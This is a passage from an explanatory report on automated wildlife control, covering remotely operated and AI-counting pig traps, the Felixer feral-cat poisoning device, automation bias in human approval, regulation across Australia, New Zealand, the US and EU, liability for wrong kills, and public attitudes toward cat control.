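| South Carolina | Density down 53% | Density down 33% | Baiting beforehand, shooting of stragglers |
| Four southeastern states | At least 88% of targeted pigs caught | At least 88% caught | Nets still admitted latecomers |
| Georgia property | 86–97% of pigs present caught | 65% caught | Size of trap, preparation of pigs |
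| Hawaii | Not tested | Population down 82% | A fence kept other pigs out |

A person is probably better than a tripwire at catching whole groups, but trappers can get much of the same benefit by using a net or by waiting to set the tripwire until the whole sounder feeds inside the trap. *Spatial behavior of socially isolated wild pigs (Sus scrofa) following sounder removal* reports using the second method at some sites. The wire was strung 40 to 50 centimetres above the ground at the back of the trap, where small pigs and other animals were less likely to trip it.

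### What the person adds

The person helps mainly by comparing the pigs in the trap with the group in the earlier pictures, and waiting if any are missing. Catching 88% of a sounder of eight still leaves about one pig, and if that pig is a pregnant sow, the trapper may soon have a new sounder to catch. But when a pig still refused to enter after two weeks of regular visits, Kilgo and colleagues' crews stopped waiting, caught the others, and tried to shoot the last one at a nearby bait site.

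The operator can also leave the trap open when a deer walks in. eXtension's *Traps & Trapping*, an American guide, lists this as an advantage of phone-operated traps. This makes sense because deer eat corn too, but neither the Oklahoma nor the South Carolina trial reports how many deer the operators spared. The guide also suggests setting snares around a trap to catch pigs left outside. Nobody approves what a snare catches, so a trapper who follows this advice gives up some of the protection that the button provides.

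Even a trapper who catches whole sounders may not keep pig numbers down. In a typical area with phone-operated traps, Kilgo and colleagues' crews removed 40% more pigs in the first year than were there at the start, but density only halved because pigs kept breeding and moving in.

### What the person costs

Pigs mostly feed at night, so somebody has to be awake to press the button. In the study of isolated pigs, an observer monitored live video from 5 p.m. to 6 a.m. *ICTを用いた大型檻、罠の遠隔監視・操作と捕獲の自動化の融合技術*, a manual on automatic traps from Japan's Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries, describes a trapper who likes getting alerts but finds it hard to wait for animals to enter, especially in the middle of the night.

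Trappers can shorten the wait by changing when the pigs eat. Pinkston set automatic feeders to scatter corn at dusk and caught pigs in the mobile corral traps an average of 30 minutes after sunset. The average for the suspended trap, which Pinkston used only seven times, was more than four hours after sunset.

The equipment is also expensive. Kilgo and colleagues put the price of a phone-operated trap at $4,600 to $8,800, before delivery and the phone plan. Where there is no phone signal, the operator needs another link. In southern Italy, Verde, Esposito and colleagues sent video from their cage over Wi-Fi to a station 563 metres away and closed the doors by long-range radio (*Wild Boars’ Selective Capture with IoT and Electronic Devices Solutions*, 2025). This works only if someone can set up a station nearby.

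Their cage can also close without the operator's approval. Electromagnets hold its doors open, so the doors fall if the power fails. To close them deliberately, the operator has to press a button twice, once to alert the system and once to confirm. The second press protects against an accidental touch, but not against a flat battery or an operator who has misidentified the animal.

### Gates that close themselves

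Much of the operator's work is counting, which a machine can also do. One Japanese company sells an infrared system for boar, deer and monkeys that counts the animals entering a trap. Once enough are inside, a second set of sensors checks that none remain nearby, and the gate closes. The system costs ¥658,850 before tax and installation, and about 180 are in use, according to a product sheet from Japan's Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries (2024).

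The Japanese manual describes a more advanced version with a camera. The software estimates how many animals are inside and outside the trap, identifies their species, and closes the gate only after repeated checks match the trapper's settings. The manual notes that trappers worry about letting a machine make the capture.

Researchers in New South Wales, Australia, have built a similar system for pigs. Their camera, the Intelli-cam, counts pigs and closes the gate of a trap called PigIT when the count reaches a preset number. Intersect Australia's *How AI is Revolutionising Pest Animal Control in NSW* reports that trials beginning in July 2025 led to successful captures. Intersect, which helped develop the system, gives no figures for how often it miscounted or trapped the wrong animal. ARDC's *Smart Traps* reports that the prototype alerted the research team remotely.

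A gate set to close at a preset number of pigs works only if the trapper's earlier count was right and the group has not changed. If two sows have joined since, the gate may close with two pigs outside, whereas a person watching the video might see them. If piglets are hidden behind adults, the camera could undercount and the gate could stay open all night.

A landscape board in South Australia uses software to count pigs, but staff decide when to arm the trap. In Murray Pioneer's *How smart tech is reshaping feral pest control* (2026), the board explains that the software identifies pigs in pictures from remote cameras and estimates the size of the group, so staff can arm the trap when the whole group is there. The board removed 221 pigs in 18 months, but the article does not compare this with trapping without the software.

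### The second check

Pressing the button closes the trap's gate but does not kill the pigs. Someone must then come and shoot them, and that person sees the animals first. *Stress Assessment of Wild Boar (Sus scrofa) in Corral-Style Traps*, a German study, reports an average of 1 hour 32 minutes between the gate closing and the shooting. The longest wait in 27 captures was 2 hours 17 minutes.

The person who arrives can also decide not to kill. Queensland rangers caught 18 pigs by dropping a suspended trap, then killed 17 and released one with a satellite tracking tag in its ear, according to the Queensland Department of Environment and Science's *Suspended trap getting the drop on feral pigs*.

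Any trap that catches animals alive allows this second check, even if nobody presses a button to trigger it. This includes tripwired traps, passive nets and automatic gates. An automatic gate captures animals without human approval, but a person still approves each death. For large animals, this may be a good compromise, because nobody has to stay awake and a mistaken capture is usually reversible. However, a deer caught at midnight may panic or injure itself before anyone arrives, whereas an operator watching the video would have left the gate open.

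### Does the person keep paying attention?

A person who approves every alert without looking adds little protection, and the same problem arises with human control of weapons. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice "automation bias". The best evidence for it comes from experiments in which the machine is sometimes wrong.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those working without it. When it wrongly prompted them to act, they did so about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges showed that the prompt was wrong.

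Experts also accept wrong advice from machines. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

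Neither experiment involved wildlife control, and the Oklahoma and South Carolina trials did not measure how often operators pressed the button by mistake. Automation bias is probably a small problem with the basic phone-operated traps, because a motion alert does not identify the species. The decisions are also infrequent. Pinkston made 81 captures in 32 months, about two or three a month, which leaves time to look carefully at each one.

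The risk is greater when software labels the animals first, as in South Australia and Italy. An operator might accept the label "pig" without checking, or trust a count that leaves out animals at the edge of the picture. More accurate software could increase the risk, because an operator who has seen a hundred correct labels in a row has little reason to check the next one closely. The risk would also grow if one person had to approve strikes by hundreds of small kill traps, since a later visit to the trap couldn't undo a mistaken kill.

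An inattentive operator is less dangerous than one who trusts the software too much. If the operator falls asleep, the gate stays open and the pigs leave. The trapper loses a night's work, but no deer gets caught. An operator who trusts the software too much presses the button even when the software is wrong, which is when a human check is supposed to help. Trapping programmes could measure this over-trust by occasionally sending operators recorded video of a deer labelled as a pig, with the gate disconnected, and counting how many press the button.

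## Who approves a device that kills by itself?

In Australia and New Zealand, where most of these devices operate, several bodies share approval. Pesticide regulators assess the poison, animal welfare law covers how an animal dies, and public land agencies decide which devices may operate on the land they manage. The classifier, which determines which animal dies, gets much less official scrutiny.

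### How the Felixer became legal in Australia

The APVMA regulates poison baits up to the point of sale, and the states and territories regulate how people use them, as the Australian Government's *Threat abatement plan for predation by feral cats 2024* (2024) explains. The Felixer's gel is regulated the same way.

Before the poison cartridges had national registration, researchers used them under an APVMA trial permit. The trials in the Western Australian forests were run by the state's conservation department, DBCA, which listed four other approvals they needed. Three came from within the department, through its animal ethics committee, its feral cat working group and its 1080 approval process, and the fourth came from the Department of Health.

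In June 2020, the New South Wales Environment Protection Authority (NSW EPA) issued an order allowing trials of loaded Felixers. NSW EPA's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge Trial) Order 2020* (2020) required the machines to stand at least 150 metres from any home and 20 metres from any waterway. Users had to sign an indemnity form and, where possible, time the work for when vulnerable native species were least active. The first loaded Felixers in the state began operating at Sturt in March 2021.

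National registration followed in late 2022, according to Pedler and colleagues, or in February 2023, according to Dempster's *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria*. On 23 December 2022, New South Wales replaced its trial order with the NSW EPA's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022*, which allowed private landholders and their agents to use the device.

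| Condition | Trial order, 2020 | Current order, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Sites approved in writing by the parks service | Any property, with the landholder's written consent |
| Training | Manufacturer's course | Manufacturer's course for end users |
| Notice to neighbours within 1 km | At least 3 days | At least 72 hours |
| Longest gap between checks | 2 months, or 4 without vehicle access | None set |
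| Non-target deaths | Users must report them to NSW EPA | No reporting duty |

Under both orders, a specially trained officer, often a public servant, must assess the risks before handing over any cartridges, and can refuse. Under the current order, the user must also follow any precautions in that assessment. The officer could ask how often the machine misidentifies the animals at that site, but the order doesn't require this.

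Users must also follow the national label, which may cover some of what the current order leaves out. The APVMA lets them load only 10 of the Felixer's 20 cartridge slots unless monthly servicing is impractical, according to the Centre for Invasive Species Solutions. That suggests the regulator expects someone to visit about once a month.

The old duty to report deaths covered only non-target animals that the poison killed, not those that the machine fired at by mistake but didn't kill, and users could report only the deaths they knew about. Poisoned animals can die hundreds of metres from the machine, as the collared cats at Sturt did. With two months between checks, staff would have found few carcasses of animals without collars. A duty to report every wrong firing would have been more useful and easier to meet, because the Felixer photographs each one.

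### What a two-week test can show

The Centre for Invasive Species Solutions tells managers to run a Felixer in photo-only mode for at least two weeks before loading it, and not to load it if it has misidentified more than 0.5% of non-target animals as targets. Where the law protects dingoes, the Centre also tells managers to keep the device unloaded while dingoes are having pups.

Two weeks is a short time to measure an error rate that low. At Sturt, each Felixer recorded about 3.5 non-target events a night, or about 49 in two weeks. One mistake in 49 events is a 2% error rate, so the machine would pass only if it made none. But a machine that misidentified 2% of non-targets, four times the limit, would have about a 37% chance of making no mistakes in 49 events and passing.

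As a rule of thumb, it takes about 600 non-target events without a mistake to show that the error rate is below 0.5%. One Felixer at Sturt would have needed around 170 nights to record that many, while nine, the most that ran there at once, would have needed about 19. Managers with several Felixers can therefore get a useful answer in a few weeks by pooling the results, provided the sites have similar animals.

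The limit also does not account for how much harm a mistake would do. In the Western Australian forests, standard mode misidentified 0.75% of non-target animals, so a manager who applied the limit to that total could not have loaded the machines in that mode. Yet most of the misidentified animals were woylies, which the gel would hardly affect. The overall rate at Sturt was well within the limit, but one of the animals misidentified there was a bilby, which is far more sensitive to the poison. A separate limit for each species, stricter for those that 1080 easily kills, would protect native animals better than a single limit for all species.

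At Sturt, the land manager, the parks service, set the strictest control on recognition. It required conservative mode for the first 24 months as a condition of the trial and lifted the restriction for the last six, Pedler and colleagues report. It could do this because the trial was in a national park. The current New South Wales order has no rule on targeting modes, so a private landholder faces such a limit only if the label or the officer's risk assessment includes one.

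### Victoria and Tasmania limit the land

Victoria took longer to accept the device. In 2018, the state declared feral cats a pest on Crown land run by its environment department, Parks Victoria, Phillip Island Nature Parks and four alpine resorts. Only agency staff and their agents would control the cats, according to the Premier of Victoria's *Feral Cats Declared As A Pest Animal In Victoria* (2018). Five years later, a member of parliament asked the agriculture minister, Gayle Tierney, to rule out the Felixer. Tierney replied that Victoria did not allow 1080 poison for feral cats, as recorded in the Parliament of Victoria's *1080 poison* (2023).

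Victoria changed its position in late 2025 and now allows Felixer cartridges on specified Crown land, but only for feral cats. Senior public land managers must apply to Agriculture Victoria for a permit, and the agency expects them to use the device mainly in remote areas, Dempster reports.

Agriculture Victoria already offers a permit for uses of 1080 that its standard rules don't allow, though it may handle Felixers differently. In the *Application for a section 25A permit*, applicants provide evidence that the poison will work and that they can manage the risk to other species. They also attach a map showing nearby houses, schools and watercourses. The form has no question about software or error rates, although applicants could include information about them as evidence on risk.

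Victoria's general rules for 1080 are stricter about mistakes than the current New South Wales order. Under Agriculture Victoria's *Directions for the Use of 1080 and PAPP Pest Animal Bait Products* (2024), users must report every suspected poisoning of a non-target animal, including domestic dogs, and take all reasonable steps to recover carcasses during baiting and for 14 days afterwards. Agriculture Victoria wrote these rules for baits and for spring-loaded ejectors, which release poison when an animal pulls on them. The rules would also suit a Felixer well, except that managers buy the machine partly to avoid having people on site, and someone has to be there to search for carcasses.

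Tasmania names the places where people may use Felixers. NRE Tas' *Group Permit for the management of invasive (non stock) species* lists projects on Bruny Island, King Island and several smaller islands. Similarly, Rickards and colleagues suggested starting on islands without Tasmanian devils.

The national plan, which the federal government made with every state and territory except Queensland, aims to make Felixers available throughout the country. It gives that action very high priority and assigns it to the APVMA and Thylation, an awkward pairing because the APVMA has to judge Thylation's products impartially. The plan also acknowledges that new ways of delivering poison, including Felixers, need further trials to inform their regulation, although the cartridges had already been on the national register for about two years.

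### What New Zealand tests in a trap

In New Zealand, a poison-spraying device such as the Spitfire needs a registered poison, but an AI trap that kills by striking does not. The Department of Conservation (2026) set out the main rules in a response to an information request. All its work must comply with the Animal Welfare Act 1999. It can use only poisons registered under a separate 1997 law, and must follow the Ministry for Primary Industries' conditions for using them.

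The department uses kill traps that meet the standards of the National Animal Welfare Advisory Committee. The committee's guideline grades a trap by how quickly it makes test animals irreversibly unconscious, and Class A is the higher of the two passing grades. A pass applies to a particular species, so a trap that kills stoats quickly enough may still fail for possums.

Manufacturers can legally sell a kill trap that has not passed these tests. The standards matter mainly because large buyers insist on them. They cover how a trap kills, not which species it strikes, so a trap could earn Class A for rats even if it also struck every parrot that came near.

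In some AI traps, the software can also affect how an animal dies. If an update made the Multi-trap's check on an animal's position less strict, the trap might strike more stoats in the wrong place, and its earlier welfare results would no longer apply. This risk is lower with the AT520-AI because an animal must still break a fixed beam to trigger the strike.

No national body is responsible for certifying that a trap can recognise a kea. The department acted as a land manager when it cleared the AT520-AI for kea habitat, much as the New South Wales parks service did when it chose the Felixer's mode. The department can also act against outside groups that break the conditions of their permission to work on conservation land. In July 2026, it was about to introduce online permits to make it easier to trap feral cats on that land, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Permit system for feral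 cat trapping to be rolled out* (2026). Those permits could require results from local use in photo-only mode before anyone arms an AI trap.

#### Can an alert replace a visit?

Rules on checking live-capture traps exist mainly to limit how long an animal is held. The Department of Conservation says in its letter that its staff and contractors check these traps daily, and it does not mention remote alerts as a substitute. In the United States, each state sets its own interval, with many requiring a daily check and others allowing several days. Whether an electronic alert counts as a check depends on the wording of each state's rules.

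An alert can be better for the animal than a daily visit, because someone can set out as soon as the gate closes. But if the transmitter fails, a trap with an animal in it looks the same on the phone as an empty one. A sensible rule would accept remote monitoring only if the trap sends a regular signal that it is working, and require a visit whenever that signal stops.

### Poisons, devices and AI law in the United States and Europe

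US federal law controls poisons much more tightly than machines. A company must register a pesticide, such as a pig bait, with the US Environmental Protection Agency (US EPA) before selling it. A machine that kills insects by purely physical means, such as a mosquito laser, doesn't need to be registered, although the company must register the place where it makes the device and must not mislabel it. The legal definition of a pest-control device also excludes equipment for applying pesticides if it is sold separately from the pesticide. A Felixer sold without its cartridges would probably be excluded, so the US EPA would have to control it through conditions on the poison.

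The US EPA required users of the M-44, a spring-loaded tube that fires sodium cyanide into the mouth of a coyote that tugs on it, to inspect the devices weekly and record every one that had gone off, the apparent reason, and the species killed. The M-44 has no software and cannot distinguish a coyote from a dog. Neither New South Wales order requires Felixer users to account for each discharge, although they could do so far more easily because their machines take pictures.

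European Union law on biocides also separates poisons from mechanisms. It covers substances that control pests by means other than physical or mechanical action, so it applies to a poison gel but not to the bar of a trap.

The EU AI Act does little to fill the gap. Its list of high-risk uses concerns people, in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and has no category for pest control or harm to animals. AI can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products, including some machinery. Companies that supply high-risk systems must report serious incidents, which include serious harm to property or the environment. A dead pet might count as harm to property, and a large kill of protected birds as harm to the environment, but companies would have to report them only if the device were already high-risk for another reason.

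In *Governing AI's Impact on Nonhuman Animals*, Parker and Coghlan call the law on how AI affects animals "absent or limited". They want AI regulators to assess risks to animals directly, and propose permanent institutions to represent animals' interests. Felixer users must follow rules on training, permits, signs and notices, so "absent" is too strong for that device. But nearly all of those rules would be the same if the machine fired at random, so Parker and Coghlan are largely right about the part that uses AI.

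### When the software changes after approval

The NSW EPA defines a Felixer by the companies that developed and supply it, without mentioning a model or software version. The law therefore treats an older machine that measures shapes with lidar and a newer one that runs a neural network as the same device, even after updates. By contrast, the Australian pig bait HOGGONE must be used in a particular feeder, whose steel lid works the same way years after approval.

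Thylation upgraded the firmware at Sturt 11 times, about every 12 weeks on average. Pedler and colleagues report that some upgrades responded to results from trials around Australia and others followed changes in the components the company could buy. The AI model also received several new versions of its identification algorithm. Some of these changes probably improved recognition and others may not have affected it, but an operator can't know which without being told what changed.

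Neither New South Wales order requires anyone to retest a Felixer after an update. The Centre for Invasive Species Solutions recommends its two-week test before managers load the machine, but does not mention repeating it when the software changes. Repeating it after all 11 upgrades would have taken 22 of the trial's 130 weeks (17%), a considerable loss of time for a machine that already lost many nights to faults.

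Running the new software on stored records first would be cheaper. The machines at Sturt photographed more than 17,000 events, and they log each animal's speed and angle. The manufacturer could run each new version on those records and list every animal that the new version would shoot but the old one would not have. A regulator could then require a new photo-only test only if the list included vulnerable species. This would work less well after a change of camera or sensor, because the old records would not show what the new hardware detects.

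Most of the necessary data already exists. Operators at Sturt uploaded their records to a cloud system that holds Felixer data from across Australia. But the current New South Wales order requires users to record only where they place each machine, not what it fires at, and does not require them to send those records to the regulator. The national plan proposes a database of cat-control programmes that would cover harm as well as benefits, and Felixer firings would be easy to add.

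In New Zealand, the Department of Conservation lists incident reports, contractor audits and reviews after each operation among its checks. These could reveal that a trap is killing the wrong birds, provided somebody visits it or looks at its pictures. The letter does not mention retesting classifiers, and the department said in the same month that it had not formally evaluated its AI systems.

### Who answers for a wrong kill?

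In New South Wales, failing to follow the conditions of the Felixer order carries a maximum fine of A$60,000 for a person and A$120,000 for a company. A trained user who notified the neighbours, put up the signs and followed the risk assessment would not break the order merely because the machine shot a neighbour's dog. Other laws still apply, so the dog's owner might have a claim for negligence, but would probably have to show that somebody had been careless.

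Tasmania protects permit holders more explicitly. According to NRE Tas, a person with a valid permit commits no offence under the relevant Act by doing what the permit authorises. This protection is reasonable for people who follow the rules, since few would run a device if every mistake could lead to prosecution. But it means that preventing mistakes depends mostly on the permit's conditions.

In Victoria, users of 1080 baits must maintain and calibrate their equipment according to the manufacturer's instructions. That makes sense for a machine that drops baits at set intervals, because a farmer can check the spacing with a tape measure. A Felixer operator can clear the ground and clean the lens but cannot inspect or correct the neural network. Only the manufacturer can do that, and the New South Wales order does not require it to keep the software accurate.

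In New Zealand, the conservation department refers suspected cruelty to the Ministry for Primary Industries or the SPCA, an animal welfare charity, for possible prosecution. Those investigations are better suited to cases where someone set an illegal trap or left an animal in a cage for days than to cases where a trap met every standard but killed a kiwi because of a classifier error.

Assigning responsibility can be hard even when the facts are clear. When the Felixer at Sturt fired at a bilby, staff had smoothed the ground in front of it, the machine was in standard mode, and its software classed the bilby as a cat. Any of these may have contributed. An investigator would need to know the mode and software version when it fired, and whether earlier versions had spared bilbies in similar conditions. A rule requiring users to record that information would take little effort to follow, and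 without those records the manufacturer and the operator could each blame the other.

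## What do the public and cat owners accept or reject?

Most objections to cat-killing devices arise because a classifier can recognise a cat but cannot determine whether it has an owner. Researchers in the field trials counted every cat as a target, so if a machine had fired at a pet, they would have recorded a correct strike.

People also disagree about which cats are feral. The Department of Conservation, in *What you need to know* (2025), separates feral cats, which live independently of people, from pets and from strays, which live around towns and partly depend on people. The Australian Government uses only two categories in its 2024 plan, "feral" and "pet", and counts strays as feral. It acknowledges that a pet cat can become feral within its lifetime, and that a farm cat may have an owner but be wary of people.

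A cat's behaviour is not a reliable guide to whether it is feral or a pet. Addison (2025), in *NZ is taking aim at feral cats*, repeats a pest controller's remark that even a pet looks and acts feral when frightened and caged.

### How agencies try to spare pets

New Zealand protects companion cats mainly through its choice of location. The Department of Conservation said in its January 2026 letter that it chooses places such as remote backcountry, where staff are unlikely to meet a companion cat. Its guidance recommends live-capture cages in domestic and urban areas, and it puts up signs where it uses poison. Staff, contractors and community groups use a published guideline to judge whether a captured cat is feral.

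The department has also promised that "companion or stray cats will never be targeted". The letter only describes steps that "minimise the likelihood" of encountering a companion cat. Both statements can be true, because a device could still hit a cat that nobody meant to kill.

A cage trap lets someone examine a cat before deciding whether to kill it. Under the NSW Department of Primary Industries' *NSWCAT Code of practice and standard operating procedures* (2022), trappers must establish that a cat is feral before killing it, for example by looking for a collar and tag and scanning for a microchip. A collar or chip is good evidence that a cat has an owner, but a cat without either is not necessarily feral. Scanning requires holding a reader close to the animal, which is practical with a caged cat but not with one walking past a Felixer.

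Southern Lakes Sanctuary, the group that tested AI traps on captive kea, has put AI cameras on box traps for rats and stoats, whose carcasses attract cats. 1News' *Feral cats in the crosshairs of burgeoning new technology* reports that staff released any captured cats within 24 hours, as the rules then required. The group's chief executive, Paul Kavanagh, reassured owners, "If the cat is collared, we know," but that does not cover pets that have lost their collars.

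Cage traps protect pets best, but they are the hardest on the people who use them, because someone then has to kill the cat. Addison describes a meeting at which a volunteer asked what to do with a trapped cat and was told that it might have to be shot or possibly bludgeoned. Addison calls the kill trap a "moral delegate" because it spares the volunteer this task.

Choosing remote sites probably works well deep in a national park but much less well on farmland. In the trial around Dryandra Woodland in Western Australia, *Felixer™ Feral Cat Grooming Trap Study* (Bettink, Townsend and Durack, 2023) found that placing Felixers near sheds and other farm buildings was an effective way to reach many cats. Many landholders keep cats around those buildings to catch rodents.

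### Collar tags

Owners can protect a pet from a Felixer by fitting a Bluetooth tag to the pet's collar. Whenever a tag comes within 30 metres, the machine switches off for a minute.

Bettink and colleagues tested the tags with the Felixers in photo-only mode. Two pet cats on one property wore tags, and the software classed the cats as targets ten times. The tags blocked all ten would-be firings. Without the tags, a loaded machine would probably have poisoned the cats. These ten passes were apparently among the 347 that Bettink and colleagues counted as successful recognition of cats, so about 3% of those successes were passes by pets.

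The tags blocked all ten firings, which is promising, but the test was very small. A tag that failed one time in four would still block ten firings in a row about 6% of the time. One of the two cats also lost its collar and tag during the trial. The researchers concluded that owners should keep their cats in suitable enclosures, whether or not they use tags.

The tags do not protect a pet whose owner has not heard about the machine. Permit conditions that require notice to neighbours help only if the notice reaches that owner. A stray that several households feed is even less likely to get a tag, because nobody considers it theirs. A tagged pet asleep in a shed could also protect feral cats by accident, because its tag would keep switching off the Felixer outside.

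Dog owners have less to worry about. The Felixers around Dryandra classed none of 181 dog passes as targets, whether or not the dogs wore tags. But the Centre for Invasive Species Solutions warns that older models may pose an unacceptable risk to small dogs and puppies.

### What surveys show

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Predator Free New Zealand's *Measuring the perceptions of Predator Free 2050 since 2022 benchmark study* (2024), an online survey of 1,259 adults. The sample matched the national population by age, gender and region, and 41% of respondents owned a cat.

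| Statement | All who agreed | Cat owners | Non-owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feral cats are a significant problem for native species | 57% | 51% | 61% |
| Domestic cats are a significant problem for native species | 28% | 18% | 35% |
| We should actively reduce feral cats on public conservation land | 64% | 58% | 68% |
| The law should require microchipping | 56% | 52% | 58% |
| The law should require owners to keep cats indoors | 25% | 17% | 32% |

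Most cat owners support reducing feral cats on conservation land, and their support had risen from 52% two years earlier. But only 38% thought that responsible owners should keep cats indoors or on their own property. If Australian owners feel the same way, many will not follow the advice from Dryandra, and their cats will keep wandering past machines that cannot recognise them as pets.

Predator Free New Zealand campaigns for predator control, so its survey warrants some caution. The question about feral cats also referred to reducing their numbers without mentioning killing or any other method.

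Farnworth, Campbell and Adams did ask about methods in *What's in a Name?*, an older survey of 354 New Zealanders. Respondents found killing feral cats more acceptable than killing strays. Their views depended more on the expected conservation benefits, the risk of disease and the welfare of companion cats than on the welfare of the cats being controlled. If that still holds, a device that sometimes kills pets would lose more support than one that kills feral cats slowly.

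#### Australian surveys

The Australian Government reports that most of the public supports managing cats to protect wildlife. But its plan still lists a need for research into how people feel about particular methods, including poison baits and shooting.

The largest Australian survey on a new method was about gene drives, which are inserted genes that spread through a population as animals breed. CSIRO, the national science agency, surveyed nearly 4,000 people, and most supported the idea of using gene drives on feral cats, according to Cosmos' *Do Australians support genetic technology to control feral animals?*. This suggests that people are open to new technology, but a gene drive that stops cats breeding is very different from a machine that poisons them.

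Other Australian surveys are smaller or less representative. Travaglia and Miller (2018) found generally high support for killing feral cats in Melbourne, but they had only 206 responses, and only 15.7% of the people they contacted by post replied. The KI Natural Resources Management Board's *Community support for cat control on Kangaroo Island* reports that 560 of 590 people (95%) on the island supported eradicating feral cats by 2030. The board surveyed people who volunteered to take part, at local shows and by email.

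Deak (2020) asked landholders on Kangaroo Island and near the Grampians in Victoria which control methods they would accept on their own properties. Their answers varied with gender, land use, location and how much they already knew about the methods. Islanders' enthusiasm for eradication may therefore be a poor guide to what people elsewhere would accept.

#### A consultation is not a survey

From May to June 2025, the Department of Conservation invited the public to comment on its predator strategy and received 3,398 submissions. It reported that over 90% called for adding feral cats to the list of target species, better management of cats overall, or both.

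The representative survey's 64% is a better guide than the 90% to New Zealanders' support for reducing feral cats, though it came from a differently worded question. The respondents behind the 90% chose to take part, so people with strong views were probably overrepresented. The 90% also combines two different requests, so it could include people who wanted only compulsory desexing rather than killing.

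#### Nobody has isolated automation

Predator Free New Zealand did not ask about automation, and the reported results of the other surveys do not separate views on automated killing from views on killing in general. These results therefore cannot show whether people mind a machine choosing which cat to kill.

Public opinion on automated killing could go either way. Some respondents in the New Zealand survey avoided predator control because they disliked killing or handling dead animals, and one was happy for others to set traps but felt guilty doing it personally. These people might welcome a device that kills for them, while cat owners might prefer that a person check each animal first. A survey could test this by describing the same trap with the same error rate to all respondents, but telling only half of them that a person approves each kill.

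### The dispute over who counts as feral

RSPCA Australia, the country's main animal welfare charity, accepts that people need to control feral cats but objects to how the government's draft plan defines them. Its *RSPCA Submission Consultation Draft of the Revised Feral Cat Threat Abatement Plan* (2023) proposed treating any cat that depends on people, even indirectly, as domestic. Under the draft plan's two categories, a cat that several neighbours feed would count as feral. The charity warned that this label would prevent anyone from rehoming the cat where the law declares feral cats a pest.

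The charity also wanted no Felixers on the edges of towns, where pets may roam. This is sensible because the machine cannot identify pets that aren't wearing a protective tag, though farm cats would still be at risk.

The Australian Veterinary Association (2023) also thought that including other kinds of cat in a feral cat plan could cause confusion. In a later statement, RSPCA Australia welcomed investment in new technology but repeated its objection to the two categories.

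The Australian Government kept them in the final plan, replying that they only organised the document and did not override state law. For feral cats living near people, it proposed adoption where possible and humane killing otherwise. The draft had also made the RSPCA partly responsible for building public support, without consulting it. The charity asked the government to remove its name, and the final plan assigns that work to researchers, First Nations groups and "companion animal management organisations".

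New Zealand's separate category for strays is closer to what the RSPCA wanted, but a classifier is no more likely to recognise a stray than a pet, so the category protects strays only if people choose sites and methods with them in mind.

### Objections to killing and to 1080

Some groups object to any reliance on killing. *New Zealand Predator Free 2050* (2026), a brief by the international animal protection group OIPA and the charity Network for Animals, accepts the goal of protecting native wildlife but criticises the heavy use of traps and poison. The Department of Conservation says feral cats cannot become pets because they are not used to people and often live far from them. Addison counters that people often rehome stray and feral cats.

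Rehoming may work for some cats near towns, but it could not replace killing across the country. 1News reported that the conservation group Forest & Bird estimates there are nearly 2.5 million feral cats, about twice the number of pet cats. Even if that estimate is far too high, there would not be enough homes.

The Cat Protection Society of NSW (2023) wants a ban on 1080 and argues that delivering it in new ways "does not make it humane or safe". The society is right that a better classifier does not make the poison more humane for a cat that swallows it. But the delivery method does affect safety, because a Felixer keeps its gel sealed until it fires, while any animal that finds a bait can eat it.

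The society also argues that blaming cats distracts from habitat loss and climate change. The Australian Government acknowledges those threats, but says cats were the main or a substantial cause of about two-thirds of Australia's 33 mammal extinctions since colonisation. When it judges whether control is humane, it also counts the suffering of the animals that cats injure. That suffering is a reason to control cats, but not to prefer 1080 to a gentler poison.

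RSPCA Australia wants to phase out the broadscale use of 1080 and to test the Felixer with PAPP (para-aminopropiophenone), a poison it considers more humane. PAPP stops the blood carrying oxygen, and the charity says it was developed mainly to replace 1080.

But PAPP is not ready to replace 1080. In an early trial that the RSPCA cites, 14 of 16 cats swallowed a PAPP gel, but only about half died, with no obvious signs of pain. If the same happened in the field, some of the surviving cats might learn to avoid the Felixer. The gel has also been hard to spray through the machine's nozzles, and PAPP endangers goannas, which are large native lizards.

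### Farmers and Indigenous land managers

Farmers have reason to want fewer feral cats because cats spread toxoplasmosis, an infection that can make sheep abort their lambs. Morgan writes in *The tide turns* that New Zealand farmers are tired of culling cats to prevent it, and that the SPCA supports killing feral cats humanely. Morgan runs the Predator Free New Zealand Trust, which campaigned to add feral cats to the target list, so this account of both groups' views comes from an advocate.

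A Felixer can also put a farmer's animals at risk. Around Dryandra, the machines classed eight of 683 sheep passes as targets, all by lambs. Bettink and colleagues recommend fencing lambs away from the machines or using the machines at other times of year. Farm cats are harder to protect because they roam around the sheds where the machines work best. The researchers say cats are generally poor at controlling rodents in the long term, but a farmer who disagrees has good reason to refuse the machine.

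Before drafting its plan, the Australian Government consulted 100 First Nations ranger groups and organisations through interviews and surveys. Most considered feral cats a problem because they kill native animals, including culturally important species. Opinion in the wider communities was more mixed. Some people felt that feral cats now had a place in the system. Many distinguished feral cats from community cats, but classifiers cannot make that distinction.

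Several concerns were about methods. Some groups feared that dingoes would eat poison baits, and some thought it wasteful to kill an animal without eating it. Many preferred to manage the whole ecosystem, for example by using fire in ways that make it harder for cats to hunt. Nathan reviewed the literature on Māori attitudes in New Zealand and found a similar pattern of general support for controlling feral cats, with some reservations about methods.

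The government responded by making support for First Nations objectives and expertise one of the plan's principles. Using a Felixer partly addresses the concern about dingoes because it leaves no bait on the ground, but the concern about waste remains, since nobody could safely eat a cat that had swallowed 1080.

This matters most in parts of the western deserts, where First Nations people track and hunt feral cats for food and medicine. A cat can keep moving for hours after a Felixer sprays it with poison gel, and the gel may not be visible, so a hunter could catch a poisoned cat without knowing it. Managers would need to agree with local hunters on where and when to use the machines.

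## May a machine decide to kill an animal without a person approving it?

Many people who object to the Felixer would object just as strongly to a poison bait or a rifle, because they oppose killing cats by any method. To consider automation separately, suppose that managers have good reason to kill an animal and will do it with or without an automated device. The remaining question is whether a person ought to approve that particular killing.

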